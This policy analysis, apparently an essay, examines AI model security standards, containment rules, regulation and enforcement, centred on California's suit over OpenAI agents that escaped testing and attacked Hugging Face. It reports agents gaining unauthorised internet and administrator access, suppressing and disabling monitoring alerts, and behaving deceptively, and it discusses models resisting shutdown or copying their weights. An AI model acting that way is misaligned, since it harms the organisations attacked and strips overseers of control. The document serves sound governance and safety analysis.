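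The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model theft as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

People can also gain access to a model without taking its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible if the group had copied the weights.

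### What laws and company policies ask for

| Rule | What it asks of the developer | Does it name a standard that others can test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Set a "security goal" that states which attackers its measures should stop, and meet it | Partly. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, plus any others the developer expects |
| SB 53 (California) | Describe how it approaches cybersecurity for unreleased weights | No |
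| RAISE Act (New York) | Describe in detail how it handles the same subject | No |
| OpenAI's High standard | Have security controls suited to a High-capability model | No attacker or RAND level |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 (2025 wording) | Be "highly protected" against most attackers | Partly. It lists the attackers |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Match a recommended RAND level for each capability level | Yes, from SL2 to SL4, but only as a recommendation |

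The EU Code is the most demanding of the legal texts. Its minimum list of attackers resembles RAND's SL3, but a company that expects state hackers must include them as well. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to deny that they expect them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how both are working to counter foreign spies. The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is sensible because stealing it would add little risk.

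OpenAI's public summary of its European framework mentions encryption, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access, and outside penetration tests, but doesn't name the attackers these measures are meant to stop. The full version that goes to the EU's AI Office may name them, but the public hasn't seen it and so can't check whether the company's security meets its goal.

California and New York require companies only to describe their security, so a company has the same reason to be vague about it as about the rest of its framework. A promise to meet SL3 would be enforceable, whereas a promise of "industry-leading protection" would commit the company to almost nothing.

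Company policies vary just as much. AI Lab Watch, a blog that criticises AI companies' safety plans, judged OpenAI's standard vague and roughly equal to SL2 or slightly better. The 2025 text of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is more precise. It covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Google DeepMind recommends about SL4 for models that have largely replaced people in AI research, though AI Lab Watch doubted that the company had a credible plan to reach that level.

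A regulator that wanted a testable rule could require RAND's 262 controls for SL3, but companies might tick off the list and overlook a weakness specific to their own systems. The regulator could also test the security directly, for example by giving an outside team three months and an ordinary employee's login to try to copy a harmless file that stood in for the weights. If the team succeeded, this would show that completing the list hadn't made the weights secure, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove that a more capable team would also fail.

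A common standard matters because a thief can choose the easiest target. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing from each within a year. It then has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one model (1 − 0.8^3). If one developer halves its risk, the chance falls only to 42 percent. If all three do, it falls to 27 percent.

### Rules for containing a model

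After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tightened its network restrictions, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (access that stays on even when nobody needs it), Help Net Security reports. Laws and standards can require such measures in general terms and leave the engineering to the developer.

| Requirement | What an auditor could check |
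|---|---|
| No live internet access during training or risky tests | Whether connections fail, and who approved each exception |
| Least privilege: each model gets only the access its task needs | Whether permissions match the task and end with it |
| Logged activity | Whether the records are complete and the model cannot change them |
| A tested means to stop a run | How long a surprise drill takes, from the alarm to the last process |

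Standards written for other purposes already include some of this. The European standards body ETSI calls for least privilege and auditing on AI computing platforms and bans remote use of the most powerful administrator accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The EU Code comes closer to containment by treating theft or sabotage by the model itself as an insider threat. The state laws address how a developer manages the risk of a model evading oversight but don't list any of the four measures.

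Disconnecting a model from the internet doesn't isolate it completely, because training still needs data and software from outside. Under the SL5 draft, this material would stay in a separate area until automated tools and people had checked it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known detection method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A company that deploys an agent to work online has to rely mostly on least privilege, logs and the ability to stop the agent.

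Security measures that stop spies also may not contain the model itself. The SL5 draft recognises that a misaligned model could act as an insider, and many of its measures would help, such as running experiments conducted by AI outside the weight enclaves. But this version includes nothing designed specifically for misaligned models, so a company could follow it in full and still need further controls.

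Internal and outside testers have found weaknesses in both containment and monitoring at leading companies. Rules should therefore require developers to repeat the tests for each more capable model, since it may get past barriers that contained its predecessor.

### What security costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation being monitored, one of the few published figures for this overhead. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips could do 83 percent as much work with monitoring as without it (100 ÷ 120). The actual overhead varies between training and evaluation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques from ordinary business computing may not cope with the amount of data that AI systems handle.

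Delay may cost more. When OpenAI announced its new controls in August, a significant number of projects had to wait until staff moved them to upgraded systems. OpenAI hasn't published the cost. As a rough illustration, if 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for the 11 days of OpenAI's September halt would waste about $53 million, though in practice a company can use some of the chips for other work. The expense also puts pressure on the person who has to decide whether an alarm is serious, because in this example each hour of a halt would cost $200,000.

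SL5 would change how companies train models. Under the draft, each weight enclave must fit in one building, and any transfer above the data limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Developers who spread a training run over several sites might have to exchange updates once a day by courier, and according to the draft, such training may not be feasible.

Safety research would also slow down. Scientists who study a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights, so they would have to work inside an enclave with approved code. If each change took a working day to approve, approvals would add 20 working days to an experiment that needed 20 revisions.

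Outside assessors want broad access, while security experts want fewer people to have access to the weights. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors use interfaces that prevent copying, which eases the conflict. Assessors still learn secrets, as do readers of published papers. A company that stops publishing its training methods protects its lead but may also withhold safety techniques that rivals could use. Companies could reasonably publish methods that mainly make models safer and protect those that mainly make them more capable, though many methods do both.

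These costs would be hardest on smaller companies. A RAND study of seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. Requiring the strictest security only for models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small companies. Those with a dangerous model would still have to pay, because a stolen model is just as dangerous when a small company built it.

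### Whether a company can resist a state alone

The evidence suggests that a well-run company can stop most criminals and dishonest employees by itself, but not a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's 2024 report indicated that reaching SL5 would probably take government help. Money is part of the problem, but a company also can't read classified reports about who is planning to attack it, search government files on a job applicant or threaten another country with retaliation.

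For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what would improve AI security most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Other proposals included sharing classified intelligence with companies, vetting staff and using public money for protection that no company could justify commercially. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations, as the paper discloses.

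Others want to go further. Nevo proposes a national "sprint" towards SL5. Arnold (2025), who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, still argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the leading developers should be treated as strategic national assets. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the companies themselves should "be required to do a lot more".

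Government help would come with conditions such as security clearances, which could exclude many foreign researchers and slow hiring. Employees who learn classified information may be unable to discuss a danger with assessors or the public, which would weaken the disclosure rules. Officials who guard a data center may also want to use the model inside it for spying or war. RAND based its levels mostly on the threat of foreign thieves, and its researchers warn that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations at home.

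These drawbacks vary a good deal with the kind of help. The government gains little control over a company by warning it that a certain group is targeting its suppliers, or by testing its defences. It gains more by vetting staff, and the most by running the site. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5, and suggest that classified contracts or a new law might be necessary. Such a law could also state that protecting a model gives an agency no right to use it, and require a separate, recorded decision before any official gets access.

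## Who can enforce the rules, and what happens when they are broken

A law on security or containment changes little unless someone can detect violations and act on them. In the United States, enforcement has mostly fallen to state attorneys general, who can sue after a developer breaks the law. The European Commission can go further and order a company to withdraw a model.

### From a promise to a licence

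A government could let developers decide whether to adopt a safety measure, such as keeping hacking tests off the internet, or it could make the measure a condition of training a model at all. There are several options in between.

| Form of rule | How it would apply to hacking tests | If the developer breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The developer promises to isolate them | Criticism, perhaps lost customers | White House Accord |
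| Duty to follow its own policy | The developer writes the rule and the law holds it to that | A fine, though the developer could have promised less | SB 53 |
| State standard | Officials decide how much isolation is enough | A fine, or an order to fix the problem | California's recommendations of November 2026 |
| Licence | The developer must show that its isolation works before it trains or releases a model | It has to stop, and may lose the licence | No EU or American law on frontier models |
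| Liability | Nobody prescribes isolation, but the developer answers in court for an escape | Damages, penalties or a court order | California's suit against OpenAI |

The White House Accord has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company merely for failing to hire the auditor it promised. But a company that falsely told customers it had followed the Accord might face a claim for deceiving them.

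A licence requirement makes developers wait for officials' approval, which reverses the usual default. This suits irreversible harms, but officials' mistakes also stop harmless work. Suppose 40 models a year need a licence and two of them are dangerous. If reviewers reject 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones, they stop 1.8 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones a year on average. Many people would accept that trade-off if a dangerous model could start a pandemic, but few would if it could only crash a website.

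Under liability law, officials don't have to predict how a model will fail, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion caused a pandemic that cost $5 trillion, courts could recover at most 2 percent of the loss. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, which are the main concern of these rules.

Whoever writes the rules must also decide how detailed to make them. They can set a broad principle, such as "keep hacking agents contained", or a specific rule, such as "no test may run with a live internet connection". Schuett and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), recommended starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and moving towards detailed rules as regulators learn more.

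The Hugging Face attack shows why the order might matter. OpenAI had denied many of its agents internet access, and they got out anyway. A company could therefore comply with the detailed rule on paper and still lose control of its agents. A regulator applying the principle could have asked whether the isolation worked, but it would have needed staff able to judge the answer, because otherwise the developer decides what the principle means.

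Dean Ball proposed a way round the shortage of expert officials in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies can pay staff more than a government agency can and revise their standards faster. But they would also compete for developers' business, which could reward the most lenient. The plan therefore depends heavily on the government being willing to withdraw a lax certifier's authority. Otherwise, the public would lose the ability to sue certified developers over such misuse and get little in return.

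### What regulators can do now

The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

| Enforcer | Information it can demand | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, and access to the model for an evaluation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
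| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Evidence by subpoena; the Act's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | None in the Act |
| New York's attorney general, under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Evidence by subpoena; the Act's reports go to a state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None since the amendments removed the release ban |

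The Commission can also discuss a problem with the developer first and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop the developer from using it in California, and it would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue (an invented figure), the European maximum fine of 3 percent is $1.2 billion, while the Californian maximum of $1 million is about 13 minutes' revenue. In the earlier illustration, leaving 100,000 chips idle cost $200,000 an hour, so the Californian maximum equals the cost of five hours' delay. A company that skipped a one-day safety check would save more than it could lose to a single Californian fine, even if it was certain to get caught. If it had only a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected maximum fine would equal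 the cost of half an hour's delay in California and 25 days' delay in Europe.

This slightly overstates the weakness of the American fines, since a company can be fined for many violations and would want to avoid the publicity. It also assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. Still, $1 million seems to me too low to affect a decision about a training run. Illinois' yearly audits, which start in 2028, may do more for enforcement than a higher fine would, because an attorney general can rarely see what happens inside a company.

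California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 through a civil penalty (Governor of California, 2025). In an early test of the law in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance," and the state would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

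No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public since then. The Commission also does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or ordered one to withdraw a model during its first four months with the power to do so. That is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of fines and withdrawal orders is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

### California's suit against OpenAI

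On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His office's statement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

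The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new vulnerabilities and sometimes behaved deceptively, but removed safeguards from them during training and experiments, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to run such tests in secure environments with constant oversight, and that it didn't follow its own internal policies.

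The complaint also covers attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that a loss of control isn't necessarily a cyberattack, and that the figure of more than 80 is the company's own count.

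#### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's first page cites two older statutes but not SB 53, although SB 53 was in force when the attack happened. The older laws have some advantages for the state. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death or injury, and nobody was hurt. SB 53 also punishes false statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of a company's published framework, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements to customers more generally, which could include a reassuring blog post.

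The financial penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court found one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged violations.

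A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum. A judge could require specific containment measures, which no regulator in California can do today. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and it might come years after the company used the training methods it addressed.

#### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

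His first point is somewhat persuasive. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, and a court may find it harder to call one company's conduct unreasonable if the whole industry has the same problem. The point is a weaker answer to the claim about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI itself told people.

Testers have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, so the allegation that OpenAI removed them is less damning than it sounds. The state has a better argument about how the tests were contained, because containment has to work once a developer removes a model's refusals.

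The nuisance claim is the more unusual of the two. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, which is much narrower than harm to a community. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value. If a court accepted that argument, it could act on near misses that SB 53 mostly doesn't cover. It would also have to decide how much risk is too much without guidance from a statute.

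Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Other companies may respond by publishing less, but the complaint also gives them a reason to keep publishing, because the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. This accusation, like the others in the complaint, is untested.

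The state made its allegations "on information and belief", and no court had ruled on them by late November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, but reported no new step in court.

### California's plan to go further

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), in September 2024. The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down fully. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

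After the incidents of summer 2026, California Governor Newsom changed course. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that defeated their developers' security and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that the order revived the shutdown idea from the vetoed bill.

The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline safety standards instead of the companies, and that independent organisations test models during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license these organisations and might assign them to developers.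 Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a company would bear the burden of proving that it complies with the standards. If it couldn't, a court could forbid further model development until it did. This is close to a licence, except that the developer can start without permission and a judge has to intervene to stop it. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, supports the plan and would like it to be stricter.

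#### The emergency shutdown

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The new plan would also let the state order a shutdown, effective immediately, if the danger is imminent and the developer can't or won't contain the model. Each developer would need a shutdown plan, and an independent evaluator would check whether it would work even if the model resisted or copied its weights elsewhere.

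This power would have made no difference during the Hugging Face attack, because no official knew about the attack and OpenAI's staff traced it to their own agents only a week after it ended. The power would be more useful in a long emergency, for instance if a company refused to withdraw a hosted model that was helping people attack hospitals.

A less dramatic recommendation would require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt someone, and would cut most reporting deadlines from 15 days to 48 hours. This might have helped more in July. If OpenAI had recognised its agents' unauthorised internet access in May as a loss of control, a report would have been due more than a month before the attack, though it is unclear whether the state would have known what to do with it.

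#### The cap on self-improving AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors, which then design better ones. Under the plan, developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use to do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk of recursive self-improvement unacceptable.

A cap on the share of a company's chips used for automated research may not slow that research as intended. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and AI systems do research on 20,000 of them. A 10 percent cap would cut this to 10,000. If the company then doubled its chips, it could go back to using 20,000 and still comply. If better algorithms also made each chip twice as productive for this work, automated research would run at twice its original level. A limit on total computation would account for growing chip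 counts but not better algorithms, so officials would have to revise either limit often.

AI research is just as difficult to define. An agent that speeds up a company's customer database isn't doing AI research, but the same improvement might also speed up training. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel work to escape the cap, which the law would have to prevent.

#### When it could become law

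None of this is law. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. California's constitution bars either house from acting on most bills in a regular session until the 31st day after their introduction, unless three-quarters of its members agree to waive the waiting period. Without a waiver, a bill introduced when lawmakers return on December 7 would reach a vote only after Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes over on January 4.

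Becerra has promised to act in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin noticed, however, that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown authority but not the cap.

An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but getting the extra votes could mean weaker rules. They could also pass it by a simple majority in a special session, which the new governor would have to call. It would then take effect about three months after the session ended.

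Companies could then challenge the law. Wiblin expects them to argue that it infringes free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that an immediate shutdown denies them due process. A prompt hearing after the order and a narrow test for what counts as an emergency would partly answer the due process objection.

### Proposals in Congress and Australia

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court block a model, though only on narrow grounds. A court is slower than an official who can shut a model down directly, but a judge has nothing to gain from a publicised crackdown and has to hear the developer's side. The delay could matter a lot in an emergency, but judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so the larger problem may be getting them evidence that only the developer holds. The draft would also override some state laws that bind Anthropic and other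 companies.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to a licensing system. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they had taken part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

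OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites in June 2026, and on November 10 Australia announced a plan for its own rules. It hasn't enacted the plan, so the plan doesn't yet give Australian officials any new powers over foreign developers.

### Whether federal law should override the states

In 2025, Congress considered a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* (California Attorney General's Office, reposted) describes his opposition to the ban. The Senate removed it from a bill that July. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a general override would still require an act of Congress.

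The argument for one national law is strongest where state rules conflict. A developer that trains one model and sells it everywhere does not make it safer by filing the same incident report under three deadlines. Separate state lawsuits could also lead to different court orders about the same product. On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own courts over ChatGPT's alleged risks to children and other vulnerable people, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

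So far, though, the three state laws on frontier models are much alike. The conflicts could become more serious if states start to set technical standards, since one state might not accept a test that another has approved.

A milder remedy is for states to count compliance with certain outside commitments as compliance with their own rules. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code would have kept developers under fairly demanding duties, but a federal agreement could contain almost any terms, so California would have given up its own rules without knowing what would replace them.

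Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. A federal minimum would let states keep acting when Congress is slow, though it would cause some duplication. A federal law that bars states from going further is defensible if it contains real duties and someone enforces them. If it only cancels state laws, it would leave just the Accord, which nobody can enforce. Based on what he hears in Washington, Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override state laws in the current session, and that supporters of an override would struggle to find the votes in the next Congress.

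### Disclosure, limits or restraint

Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53's emphasis on disclosure with what they call an "evidence dilemma." AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, while a late one may leave people exposed. If California had fixed a containment standard in 2024, for example, it might have required a kind of sandbox that agents could escape by 2026, and companies would have had a legal excuse for using it. Requiring disclosure gives lawmakers evidence they can use to write a better law later.

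The suit against OpenAI makes this strategy look less reliable. If the allegations are right, the public learned of about a third of the known losses of control, and a subpoena didn't produce much more. "Trust but verify" works only if officials can get the evidence when trust fails. Singer and colleagues would agree with much of this. They describe SB 53 as a first step, and they want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement.

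People who want binding limits now disagree with those who would wait mostly about how much time there is. Wiblin argues that AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, and that progress could then run two to 20 times as fast. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, so a legislature that waited for the second would be writing its law in 2028, after the change he fears. Lawmakers can repeal a mistaken limit, but nobody can reverse the loss of control over a system that resists correction.

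That argument would be very strong if the date were reliable, but the date comes from an advocate's reading of early evidence, and nobody has a tested method for predicting when research will run without people. The case for preparing doesn't depend on the date, because even if there were only a 10 percent chance that he is right about next summer, a law that can't take effect before 2028 would be a poor plan.

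The case for restraint starts with drawbacks of regulation that people tend to overlook. Every month of delay also holds up useful work, including defences against the attacks people worry about. Detailed rules favour companies that can afford large compliance teams, and these companies usually help write the rules. Experts also move between policy work and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services, while Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Such moves can lead regulators to see the problem much as the industry does, even if nobody acts improperly.

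California has its own financial reasons to go easy on AI companies. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A governor with the power to shut down a model could face heavy pressure not to use it, and the companies would know that. Opponents argue that the same figures show how much the state could lose if it regulated badly.

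Foreign competition is a good argument against only some of these rules. A strict cap on automated research would slow American developers but not foreign ones, and the earlier arithmetic about unilateral pauses applies to it. Having to report an escaped agent within 48 hours would barely slow a developer, and an emergency shutdown power would not slow a company that keeps its models under control. I find the case for these two measures convincing even on fairly sceptical assumptions about the danger. The case for the cap depends much more on how close recursive self-improvement is and on what other countries do.

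Legislators can also create a power before officials are ready to use it. California could require the quarterly computing reports now and leave the cap unset until officials had evidence to justify one. Companies would object that even an unused cap would worry their investors, and that officials might impose one hastily after frightening news. A law could reduce that risk by requiring officials to publish their reasons for any cap and making it expire after, say, six months unless they renewed it.
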